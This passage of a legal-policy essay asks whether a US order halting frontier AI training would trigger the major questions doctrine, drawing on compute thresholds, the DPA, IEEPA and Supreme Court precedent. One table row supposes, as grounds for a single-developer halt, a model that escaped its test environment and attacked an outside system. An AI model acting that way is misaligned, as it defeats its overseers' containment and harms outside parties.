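# Whether a US government halt to frontier AI training would count as a major question

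## What a training halt order is and what the major questions doctrine asks

Under the major questions doctrine, when the executive branch claims that a statute lets it decide a matter of vast economic and political significance, US courts require it to point to words in which Congress plainly granted that power. General or ambiguous wording is not enough. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a case about power plants. An executive order telling companies to stop training their most advanced AI models would have to rest on a statute, and Congress wrote none of the likely candidates with AI training in mind. The companies would almost certainly sue and argue that a decision of this size belongs to Congress. The strength of that argument depends on what exactly the order stops.

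### Training runs and how regulators measure them

A frontier AI model is one at or near the most capable level in existence. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. During training, developers run large amounts of data through the model and adjust the parameters step by step to improve its output. The whole computation is called a training run. Only a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train frontier models. They use many thousands of specialized chips in data centers they own or rent, and a large run can take months.

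Most training runs have two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a broad range of text and other material. Developers then improve it through fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well.

Serving a model differs from training it because the parameters stay fixed while the model responds to users' requests. A halt on training would therefore block new models but leave today's chatbots and coding tools on sale. Since the same chips can usually do both jobs, a developer could use some of its idle training chips to serve customers. A court estimating the cost of a halt would have to separate companies' current revenue from the revenue they expect from models they have not yet trained.

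Regulators who want to single out the largest training runs have mostly used a compute threshold, a legal line set at a stated amount of computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model, which is different from a chip's speed, measured in operations per second. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would keep 25,000 such chips busy for about 21 weeks. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because real chips never run at full speed for that long and newer ones are much faster.

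The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it and which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows by the tenfold difference between the two thresholds in about twenty months, and many more runs will cross a threshold a few years after its adoption than the one or two that cross it in the first year.

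Which computation to count is disputed. The preamble to the EU's act counts all the computation that goes into improving a model before release, including fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and other firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so a regulator would have to keep remeasuring. The 1% figure is out of date, because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An order that ignored these improvements would let a developer keep making an existing model considerably more capable.

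Compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. But it is a crude measure of danger. Some very large models may be harmless, some small ones may be dangerous, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify which models to examine, and closer tests to settle what a developer must do. They allow for precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them when they prove unnecessary. A short halt above a threshold might fit that allowance, but a permanent one would not.

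### Why a halt needs a statute

An executive order directs the President's own officials. It can bind a private company only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives the President power over that company. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither source gave him that power. Unless the Constitution itself gives the President the power to halt AI training, a halt needs an act of Congress behind it, and lawyers most often cite three such acts.

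The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the President powers over industry for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets him require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title I also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. To order a halt under the DPA, he would have to stretch the allocation power to keep computing facilities from being used for training, but presidents have mostly used the act to increase production.

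The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act would be hard to apply to an American company that trains a model in Texas on its own chips, because the government would have to find the foreign interest in the company's investors, suppliers or customers. The Supreme Court has also read the act more narrowly than the White House did, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs.

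Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department requires licenses for exports of sensitive technology. These controls can apply inside the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. But training a model is not in itself an export, so the government would have to base the halt on what happens to the model or on who works on it.

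Of these three laws, only the DPA has an expiry date, and Congress keeps postponing it. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service gave the date as September 30 of that year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August 2 draft for a stopgap funding bill, replaces that date with December 11, 2026. The American Subcontractors Association's summary, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, also describes the DPA as continuing past September. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In October, after the old expiry date had passed, his administration announced that it would spend $150 million under the DPA to raise gasoline and diesel output, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported.

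The DPA's main titles are therefore still in force in early December 2026, but they are due to expire within days. According to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*, congressional negotiators were close to a further stopgap into late March on December 2, with the war in Iran as the main obstacle. If Congress lets the DPA lapse, four sections survive, according to the Congressional Research Service and the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*. They cover limits on wage and price controls, protection from liability for companies that comply with DPA orders, voluntary agreements between companies, and the review of foreign investments. None is a plausible basis for ordering American developers in general to stop training. The allocation power would lapse, as would the power to survey industry, which The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of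 Defense Production Act* places in Title VII. The 10^26 reporting rule rested on that survey power.

H.R. 7688, a bill before Congress, would extend the DPA by five years, but the Congressional Research Service reads it as also setting specific conditions for using Title I, which might narrow that authority. Anyone planning a halt under the DPA would need to check which version is in force at the time.

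### The two steps

A court applying the doctrine first asks whether the executive is claiming the power to decide a major question, that is, one of vast economic and political significance. If so, the court asks whether the statute contains clear congressional authorization, in words that plainly grant the power. If the question is not major, the court reads the statute in the ordinary way and adopts the meaning it finds best.

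Whether a halt counts as a major question matters most when a judge finds the government's reading of a statute somewhat better than the company's, but far from certain. The judge would ordinarily rule for the government because it has the better reading, but would rule against it if the halt is a major question, because the doctrine requires a clear grant of power. If the statute obviously covers the halt, or obviously does not, the label doesn't affect the outcome.

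The major questions doctrine used to make more difference to the outcome of a case. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency could win with the weaker of two readings if the doctrine didn't apply. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, and a statute may explicitly leave some choices to the executive.

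After *Loper Bright*, the government needs the best reading of the statute in every case, and the major questions doctrine adds only the requirement that the reading be plain. That requirement still matters a lot for a halt order because the DPA, IEEPA and ECRA are broadly worded. A phrase about allocating facilities might, read generously, cover a halt on training, but it is much harder to argue that it plainly does. How much the requirement adds is unsettled. Justice Barrett wrote in 2023 that she understands the doctrine as a way to work out what Congress most likely meant, and a judge who shares her view would see less difference between the best reading and a plain one.

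Whether a question is major is the looser of the two inquiries. Judges consider factors such as the money at stake, the political controversy and the novelty of the claimed power, but no court has set a numerical threshold. In Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission write that nobody knows whether important federal rules on AI would survive. Chief Justice Roberts had reserved the doctrine for "extraordinary cases", but they recall that any party likely to lose on precedent at the commission would reply that its case was extraordinary, and they expect litigants to do the same under the doctrine. They also raise, with some irony, the hope that the doctrine is a partisan device, since the Court had used it only against the Biden administration's policies. That hope is hard to sustain after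 *Learning Resources*, in which a plurality (fewer than half of the justices, whose opinion doesn't bind as a majority's does) applied the doctrine to President Trump's tariffs.

Justice Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia* (2022) argued that Congress writes broad statutes because it "knows what it doesn't and can't know" and wants expert agencies to be able to deal with new and large problems as they arise. The majority reasoned that Congress does not ordinarily delegate decisions of that size in vague wording, and that courts should hesitate before finding that it did. A halt on AI training would be a large decision about a new problem, since no member of Congress in 1950 or 1977 could have foreseen frontier models. Kagan's reasoning would treat that as grounds for applying a statute's general words to the halt, while the majority's would treat it as grounds for doubting that they reach so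 far. Lower courts have to start from the majority's view.

### Three hypothetical halts

"A halt to AI training" could mean an indefinite stop for a whole industry or a ninety-day stop for one company, and it would be odd if the doctrine treated these alike. Three hypothetical orders illustrate the differences.

| | Who must stop | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halt | Every developer under US jurisdiction | All training that would produce or improve a frontier model, including runs under way | No end date |
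| Threshold halt | Every developer under US jurisdiction | New runs of more than 10^26 operations, with pre-training and later training of the same model added together; runs under way may finish | Six months |
| Single-developer halt | One company that the order names, after a specific finding or incident (for example, that its model broke out of a test environment and attacked an outside system) | The run concerned, or the use of the model that came out of it | Until the company has fixed the fault, and at most 90 days |

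The numbers are assumptions. The general halt and the threshold halt both leave existing models in service and do not affect smaller research models. The threshold halt counts reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, because otherwise a developer could comply formally while moving the work to reinforcement learning. This is closer to the EU's method than to Heim and Koessler's. Only the single-developer halt is based on something a particular company or model has done.

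To decide which of these orders is major, a court would consider what developers spend on chips and data centers, what they earn, and how much of that spending and revenue the order would affect. It would also consider political evidence, above all the AI bills that Congress has debated, passed or failed to pass. The history of the statute counts too, since a power that presidents have used in the same way for decades looks less surprising than a newly claimed one. Much also depends on how broadly a judge describes the order. Government lawyers defending a threshold halt would call it a six-month delay for a handful of runs, while the developers would call it control over the direction of an industry.

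## What made a question major in the Supreme Court's cases from 2000 to 2023

A judge deciding whether a training halt is a major question would begin with the cases in which the Supreme Court considered whether other government actions raised one. Between 2000 and 2023, these cases concerned tobacco, assisted suicide, evictions, vaccination, power plants and student loans. The money at stake ranged from almost nothing to a trillion dollars, and the Court never drew a checklist from the cases. It explained its reasoning most fully in the power plant case.

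### The power plant case

Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act of 1970 is a minor provision about pollution from existing plants. It has the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit pollutants that the act's two larger programs don't cover, and the states then write the rules for each plant. The agency must set the limit at the level plants can reach by applying the "best system of emission reduction" that it considers "adequately demonstrated", after weighing cost and energy needs. Chief Justice Roberts recounted in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that the agency had used the section for only four pollutants in 45 years. Each time it had chosen equipment or practices that a plant could adopt on site, such as a filter for acid mist or a flare to burn off landfill gas.

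In October 2015 the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan applied the same section to carbon dioxide from coal and gas plants. The EPA calculated that running coal plants more efficiently would cut emissions only slightly, so it included in the "best system" a shift in electricity production from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar. A plant's owner could comply by producing less, by building or investing in cleaner generation, or by buying credits from others that had cut their emissions. The EPA set emission limits so strict that no existing coal plant could have met them without taking one of these steps. It thought coal's share of the country's electricity could feasibly fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030.

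The EPA itself projected that the plan would impose billions of dollars in compliance costs, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, projected electricity prices 10% higher in many states and a loss of at least $1 trillion in GDP by 2040. These forecasts were never tested, because the Court suspended the plan in 2016 and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The case returned to the Court only because an appeals court threw out the repeal. In June 2022, six justices held that the EPA had never had the power to adopt the plan.

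Roberts reported the forecasts in his account of the facts but cited no dollar figure when he explained why the question was major. His reasons concern the kind of power the EPA was claiming, and some would count more heavily against a training halt than others.

Roberts's first objection was novelty, because the EPA had found "an unheralded power" in a statute several decades old. He quoted Justice Frankfurter's remark, from a 1941 case, that when the officials who would be alert to use a power never assert it, their failure to do so helps show that they don't have it. A halt under the DPA would face the same objection, since presidents have mostly used that act to raise production. Roberts also objected that the EPA relied on an obscure section, a gap-filler that a senator who helped write the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act had called "never-used". The government could answer this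 second objection more easily when defending a halt, because the DPA's allocation power sits in Title I, at the center of the act, and IEEPA's main power is to block or regulate transactions.

The Supreme Court also objected that the plan changed the EPA's role as a regulator. Before 2015, the agency required only that each plant run as cleanly as it could. Under the plan, it decided how much coal power the country should have. The dissenting justices replied that every pollution rule shifts the market a little because it raises the costs of dirty plants. Roberts answered in a footnote that a rule that incidentally reduces coal's market share differs from one that sets that share. In another footnote, he doubted that the EPA could make coal plants turn into gas plants, since it had no power "to direct existing sources to effectively cease to exist".

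Both distinctions count against a training halt. Requiring developers to secure their test environments before a large run would make training more expensive, much as a filter makes sulfuric acid more expensive. If the government ordered them to stop, it would be setting the amount of frontier training at zero, at least for a time.

Roberts also considered who should make such a choice. When the EPA asked Congress for special funding, it had admitted that understanding trends in electricity transmission and storage took expertise its rules had not traditionally needed. Roberts thought Congress was unlikely to give energy policy to an agency with no particular knowledge of it, and more likely to decide for itself such basic tradeoffs as how much coal to burn and how high prices may go. Congress had also considered the plan's central idea several times. That idea was cap and trade, in which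 the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Bills to create such a scheme for carbon had failed, as had bills for a carbon tax, and the EPA's plan would have produced much the same result without a vote in Congress.

*Major Floodgates* (Jacobi and Monast, 2024) criticizes this use of failed bills, which it describes as the only concrete example the Court has given of what makes a question politically significant. It points out that in 2020 the Court had called a later Congress's failure to pass a bill a "particularly dangerous" basis for interpreting an existing law. Congress can fail to pass a bill for many reasons, including a belief that the executive already has the power.

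After Roberts decided the question was major, he looked for clear congressional authorization and found only the word "system", which he called "an empty vessel" because almost anything could be a system. Under ordinary statutory interpretation, the word might have been enough authorization.

### Gorsuch's triggers and Kagan's objection

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion giving his own reasons, and Justice Alito joined it. As Jacobi and Monast quote him, he would apply the doctrine when an agency does any of the following:

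- It claims the power to resolve a matter of great political significance.
- It seeks to regulate a significant portion of the American economy.
- It seeks to intrude into an area that is the particular domain of state law.

In *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine* (2024), the lawyer and economist Sarah Oh Lam reads the economic item on Gorsuch's list as also covering rules that force regulated parties to spend massive amounts. Hajin Kim, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told E&E News that Gorsuch seemed to make it "super-easy" to call something a major question (*Gorsuch wanted climate ruling to hobble Congress*). A general halt on frontier training would meet the political item on almost any view, and Gorsuch's list requires only one.

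The two opinions also use the statute's history at different steps. Roberts used the EPA's past practice to decide that the question was major. Gorsuch considered history only at the next step, when he asked whether Congress had clearly granted the power. There he looked at the statute's age, the agency's earlier readings of it, and the fit between the action and the agency's mission. Under Gorsuch's approach, a judge could find a halt major because of its size or the controversy around it, even if an earlier president had used the same power in the same way. Under Roberts's approach, a record of similar use would help the government at both steps.

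Legal Planet's *Whose Major Questions Doctrine?* (2023) also finds that Roberts and Gorsuch justify the doctrine differently. Roberts drew on common sense about what Congress would have been likely to delegate, though he also mentioned the separation of powers. Gorsuch's main reason was constitutional, to keep lawmaking with Congress. A judge who follows Roberts might accept that Congress meant the President to handle sudden dangers, even unforeseen ones, while one who follows Gorsuch would worry more about letting him do so under general statutory language. Gorsuch's concurrence is not binding because only Alito joined it, but Jacobi and Monast cite a count of five district court decisions that seem to rely on it at least in part.

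Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Breyer and Sotomayor. She wrote that Congress had told the EPA to choose the "best system" without any relevant qualification, and that the parties agreed that shifting generation was the most effective and efficient way to cut the plants' carbon dioxide. She thought the majority's only argument against this text was that the plan was "just too new and too big a deal". In her view, broad statutes exist to deal with exactly that situation.

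Kagan also noted that since 2015, market forces alone had led the power industry to meet the plan's national emissions target, through the same move away from coal that the plan would have required. To her this proved that the plan was moderate. It also shows that forecasts are a weak basis for deciding how major a question is. Within days of a training halt, developers would ask a court to suspend it, long before anyone could observe its economic cost. The judge would have to choose between the developers' predictions and the government's.

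### Tobacco and assisted suicide

The phrase "economic and political significance" comes from *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, which brought both under a 1938 statute. It then restricted tobacco sales to minors and advertising that reached them. The agency had a strong public health case, since smoking was causing about 400,000 deaths a year, but the Court ruled against it 5–4. According to Lam, the majority noted that the FDA was claiming control of an industry making up "a significant portion of the American economy", and did not believe that Congress had delegated so significant a decision "in so cryptic a fashion".

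Much of the opinion deals with what the FDA had said before 1996. For decades the agency had told Congress that it had no authority over tobacco products unless their makers claimed health benefits for them. Knowing this, Congress had passed several laws on cigarette labels and advertising and rejected bills that would have given the FDA the power. The majority concluded that Congress had in effect adopted the agency's view that it lacked authority. An agency can usually change its position, but Congress had passed later statutes against the background of this one. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009.

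An administration that wanted to halt AI training could weaken its own case in the same way. If officials testified that no existing law let them stop a training run, the developers would quote them in court. Asking Congress for the power and failing to get it could be worse. In *West Virginia*, Roberts cited the 1941 case to show that a failed request for an express grant of power reinforces the conclusion that the agency lacks it.

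*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) involved very little money. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Attorney General can withdraw a doctor's registration to prescribe certain drugs if he finds it "inconsistent with the public interest". In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft decided that prescribing a lethal dose for assisted suicide was not legitimate medicine. Oregon voters had legalized the practice, so doctors there would have risked their registrations by following state law. At most a few dozen people a year died under that law, and Lam's table of economic facts lists no dollar figure for the case.

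Six justices ruled against the Attorney General, rejecting the idea that Congress had given him "such broad and unusual authority through an implicit delegation". They said the "earnest and profound" national debate over assisted suicide made the indirect form of the claimed power more suspect. It also counted against the government that states regulate medical practice and that the Attorney General has no medical expertise. The case shows that a court can find a question too important for Congress to delegate in vague words without any economic evidence, but it doesn't show that controversy alone would be enough. The difference between controversy as one factor and controversy as sufficient matters more because critics of the doctrine object that opponents of a policy can manufacture controversy.

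### Evictions, vaccines and student loans

Economic figures became prominent during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress banned some evictions for 120 days in 2020, and after that ban ended, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a wider one. It relied on a 1944 statute that lets it adopt measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, by a month, and the agency then kept renewing it without further action from Congress.

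In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Court ended the eviction ban. The ban applied only to counties with high rates of infection, but according to Lam, these made up at least 80% of the country and included between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The parties disputed the cost to landlords, so the Court used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental assistance as "a reasonable proxy". It also noted that no earlier regulation under the 1944 provision had come close to this one in size.

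*National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) concerned an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that required companies with at least 100 employees to make sure their workers were either vaccinated or tested every week. The rule covered about 84 million people. Companies could be fined up to $136,532 for a willful violation, and the challengers expected billions of dollars in unrecoverable costs. The government estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives. The Court blocked the rule and found it "telling" that OSHA had never imposed anything similar in half a century.

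Jacobi and Monast criticize the justices for declaring "little doubt" about the rule's significance after citing only the number of people it covered, without discussing its specific economic impact or the political controversy around it. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but 84 million people is a large part of the American workforce, and few judges would have needed much more to call the question major.

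The Court treated both pandemic orders as matters of vast significance, although neither was permanent. The eviction ban had about five weeks left when the Court ended it, and OSHA's rule was an emergency standard that the agency by law had to replace with a permanent one within six months. A six-month limit on a training halt would reduce its cost, but these cases give little reason to think the limit alone would keep the question from being major.

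*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) involved the largest sum of any of these cases. A 2003 law, the HEROES Act, lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student aid during a national emergency. The Secretary used it to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers with federal loans, and more for those from poorer families. According to Lam, the plan would have reached 43 million people and wiped out the entire debt of 20 million of them. It would have cancelled about $430 billion of debt, and an outside budget model estimated the cost to taxpayers at between $469 billion and $519 billion. Roberts, writing for six justices, first held that the power to modify rules allowed only modest changes. He then gave the major questions doctrine as a further reason to reject the plan, noting that it would cost about ten times as much as the eviction ban.

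On the day it blocked the vaccine-or-test rule, the Court let another large vaccination order stand. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), five justices allowed the government to require vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health insurance programs for older and poorer people. The rule covered about 10 million health workers. The majority admitted that it went further than earlier rules, but pointed out that the government had long set detailed conditions for these facilities, including how they control infection, and that health workers were used to vaccination requirements. Keeping hospital staff from infecting patients was also close to the statute's purpose.

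| Case | What the executive did | People affected | Money | Age of statute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Restricted tobacco sales and advertising | Smokers and all young people | No total; a "significant portion" of the economy | 62 years | Government lost |
| *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) | Threatened the registrations of doctors who assist suicide | Doctors and a small number of patients | No figure | 36 years | Government lost |
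| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Banned evictions | 6 to 17 million tenants at risk | About $50 billion | 77 years | Government lost |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Required vaccination or weekly tests at larger companies | 84 million workers | Billions in compliance costs, according to challengers | 52 years | Government lost |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | Required vaccination at facilities taking federal health money | 10 million workers | No total | 87 years | Government won |
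| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Shifted electricity production away from coal | Electricity customers; tens of thousands of jobs | Billions in compliance costs; at least $1 trillion of GDP by 2040 | 52 years | Government lost |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Canceled student debt | 43 million borrowers | $430 billion of debt | 20 years | Government lost |

Most of the figures in the table come from Lam, who counts a statute's age from the year Congress first passed it to the year of the decision. For *Biden v. Missouri*, the one case the government won, that means counting from the Social Security Act of 1935. Congress added Medicare to the act only in 1965, but even counting from that year, the law is older than the workplace safety act in the case OSHA lost. A statute's age therefore doesn't decide much. How officials have used it since Congress passed it seems to matter more. This somewhat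 helps a government relying on the DPA, which dates from 1950, but only if it can find earlier uses that resemble a halt.

Jacobi and Monast observe that the economic impact in the Court's cases has generally been $50 billion or more, but they stress that the Court has never made this a threshold. They base the observation on three cases, about evictions, student loans and power plants. In the power plant case, they treat a trillion-dollar loss of GDP as something the Court found significant, when Roberts had only reported it as a forecast. The tobacco and assisted suicide cases have no figure, and the OSHA case has only an alleged one. An order costing $30 billion therefore isn't necessarily outside the doctrine, and one costing $60 billion isn't automatically major.

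### Counting money, people and companies

In 2017, before he joined the Supreme Court, Justice Kavanaugh dissented when the federal appeals court in Washington refused to reconsider *US Telecom Association v. FCC*, a case about net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Lam reports four factors from his dissent for deciding whether a rule is major: how much money is at stake for the companies and people it touches, how it affects the economy as a whole, how many people it reaches, and how closely Congress and the public are following the issue. Kavanaugh acknowledged that there was no bright line, but he thought the net neutrality rule was plainly major because it reached every internet provider, every company with content online and every consumer of that content. In August 2024 another appeals court suspended a later version of the rule and agreed that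 net neutrality was likely a major question.

Kavanaugh's factors are easier to apply than Roberts's reasons, because a court can get at least rough numbers for the first three. But they leave out the statute's history, so on their own they can't explain why the government won *Biden v. Missouri*, a case about a rule covering 10 million people in one of the country's largest industries. They also don't settle how many people a training halt would affect. Only a few companies train frontier models, and nobody would lose a product already in use, because today's models would stay in service. Yet hundreds of millions of people might wait longer for better models, and counting them as affected would make the total far larger.

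Lam's survey goes into more detail. She looked at the economic facts in a set of cases running from 1897 to 2024, including some that predate the doctrine or never relied on it, and sorted them into nine measures of significance:

- whether a rule reaches "a significant portion of the American economy";
- whether it is a "significant regulatory action" under the executive branch's own system for reviewing rules;
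- how many people it affects;
- how many companies it affects;
- the dollar value of the activity it touches in the economy as a whole;
- the dollar value of the activity it touches in the regulated industry;
- what the industry must spend to comply;
- whether it substantially changes the national economy;
- whether it substantially changes the regulated industry.

Lam notes that the doctrine does not depend on how the executive branch labels a rule. Under the definitions she cites, a rule is "significant" if its annual economic effect is $200 million and a "major rule" if that effect is $100 million. Agencies routinely publish major rules, and both amounts are tiny beside those in the Court's cases. Developers challenging a halt could easily show that it exceeds both amounts, but that would be very weak evidence that the halt is a major question.

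The remaining measures would support different conclusions. A halt on frontier training would directly regulate perhaps five large developers, fewer than almost any rule in the survey. Compliance costs, narrowly defined, would also be low, since a company complies by not starting a training run, although its chips may sit idle. But the order would transform the industry, because developers compete by releasing better models. Lam does not rank the measures or say how many a challenger needs. She concludes that the significance of economic facts depends on each case's context, so lawyers on each side can choose the measure that suits them.

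She also asks whether a change in a calculation can itself be a major question. A regulator can keep the same legal threshold but change whom it covers by changing how it calculates what counts towards it. For example, if the Commerce Department issued an order based on training compute, first counted only pre-training towards 10^26 operations and later added reinforcement learning, many more runs might cross the threshold. A court that looked only at the threshold could miss how much the order's reach depends on an official's choice of method.

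### The action taken and the power claimed

The cases leave open whether a court should measure what the government actually did or everything it could do if its reading of the statute were right. The Court has done both, sometimes in the same opinion.

The tobacco case is a clear example of the Court measuring the power an agency claimed. The FDA's rule mostly restricted advertising and sales to minors, but when Roberts summarized the case in 2022, he described the FDA as having claimed a power "to regulate, and even ban, tobacco products". In the eviction case the Court likewise objected to "the sheer scope of the CDC's claimed authority". It asked whether a general power to prevent disease, if it covered rent disputes, would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries for the sick or free computers for people working from home, though the CDC had ordered neither.

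Roberts reasoned in the same way about power plants. He wrote that on the EPA's reading, "it could go further" and perhaps force coal plants to stop making power altogether. The government answered that the statute prevented this, because the EPA had to consider cost and energy needs and could not threaten the reliability of the grid. Roberts replied that this argument did not limit the breadth of the claimed authority "so much as reveal it", because if the EPA alone judged how high prices could go before they became unreasonable, its power was wide even if it used that power with restraint. Kagan, whom Lam quotes, thought the plan before the Court was modest and objected that the majority had turned to the "massive consequences generation shifting could produce".

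In other passages, the Court looked at the action actually taken. In the student loan case, Roberts imagined asking the Congress of 2003 whether the Secretary could "abolish $430 billion in student loans". That is the amount this plan would have canceled, and he didn't need to ask how much more the Secretary might cancel next time. In the OSHA case, the Court counted the 84 million people the rule covered. It also accepted that OSHA could regulate risks from the virus where the job itself created a special danger, such as in laboratories that study it or unusually crowded workplaces. Even in *West Virginia*, Roberts ended by calling the question before the Court "more narrow" than the parties had made it. The Court decided only whether this plan was lawful, and left open whether a "system" could ever include more than improvements at a single plant.

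Whether a judge measures the action or the power claimed hardly matters for the student loan plan, because both were enormous. It would matter a great deal for a six-month halt limited to new training runs above 10^26 operations. If a judge measures the action, the government can describe the halt as a short delay to a handful of computations, and might persuade the judge that the question is not major.

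A judge who measures the power claimed would look instead at the government's reading of the statute. To defend the order under the DPA, the government would have to argue that a power to allocate facilities includes a power to forbid the use of a data center for training. That reading doesn't mention 10^26 operations or six months, so it would equally support a threshold a thousand times lower or a ban with no end. It might also let a president decide which other kinds of computing a data center may do. The limits come from the order, and the President could remove them by signing another one. The EPA lost even though its position was somewhat stronger, because some of the limits it relied on, such as cost, were in the statute.

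The government could reasonably reply that the Court did not, in any of these cases, strike down an order that was small on every measure because the power behind it was large. The FDA's rule covered a national industry, and the Attorney General's decision in *Gonzales*, though it involved little money, would have settled a national moral dispute against the voters of a state. Judges have discussed hypothetical uses of a power mainly when the actual use was already striking. A developer relying on these cases to challenge a truly narrow halt would be asking a court to go further than the Supreme Court did.

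The OSHA case suggests that a government lawyer should aim for an order whose limits come from the words of the statute. The Court thought OSHA could protect laboratory workers because its statute covers dangers at work. An order stopping one AI developer after a specific incident would be in a similar position if the statute authorized action against a particular company on particular findings. In *Gonzales*, the Court noted how carefully Congress had defined the Attorney General's power over a single doctor, and thought it odd that the same law would implicitly let him forbid a whole class of medical practice. If the government relied on general statutory language to stop one company, the developer could still argue that the next order might reach all of them.

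## Crypto enforcement and federal contractor orders: lower courts on what is not major

Since *West Virginia*, lawyers have raised the major questions doctrine in almost every kind of dispute with the federal government. Jacobi and Monast found it in a motion to dismiss criminal charges against someone accused of joining the January 6 Capitol riot. The Supreme Court hears few of these cases, so trial and appeals judges mostly decide the doctrine's limits.

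Lower courts' rulings on cryptocurrency are relevant to a training halt because the companies argued, as AI developers would, that their industry was too valuable for the government to control under an old statute. The federal contractor rulings are also relevant because the President himself issued the orders, and judges ruled differently on two orders that rested on the same law.

### The argument from market value

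The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. Congress defined the term in 1933 and 1934 and included "investment contracts" without explaining the phrase. The Supreme Court explained it in 1946, in a case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove and offered to tend the trees. The Court held that the buyers had an investment contract because they put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from other people's work. The SEC has applied this test to unusual investments ever since, and in recent years to many of the digital tokens traded as cryptocurrency.

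In February 2023 the SEC sued Terraform Labs and its founder, Do Kwon, for fraud. The company's tokens had collapsed the year before, losing about $40 billion in value. In June the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for arranging trades in securities without registering. Both companies denied that the tokens were securities. They also argued that even if the words "investment contract" could cover the tokens, a decision of this size belonged to Congress.

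Coinbase valued the crypto industry at around $1 trillion, about twenty times the sum in the Supreme Court's eviction case, and added that one in five American adults had owned cryptocurrency. Blockchain Association's *Coinbase Amicus Brief* (2023), which three other industry groups joined in support of the company, repeated the trillion-dollar figure and added arguments modeled on the Supreme Court's cases. It argued that the SEC had found a new power in a statute almost a century old, one that it had previously disclaimed. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, had told Congress in 2021 that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the agency. The brief also argued that Congress was still deciding what to do, citing a count of 50 digital asset bills by May 2022 and noting that many proposals at the time would give at least part of the job to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

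The industry also asked the judge to consider how much power the SEC was claiming rather than the size of the lawsuit. The Blockchain Association argued that if a security is anything people buy in the hope that someone else's efforts will raise its price, a Birkin handbag might be one, since the buyer may be counting on Hermès to keep the brand fashionable. Coinbase (2023) argued that if an artist sold paintings on Etsy and mentioned that a gallery would soon show her work, the SEC's reading would require Etsy to register as a national securities exchange.

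### Why the judges rejected it

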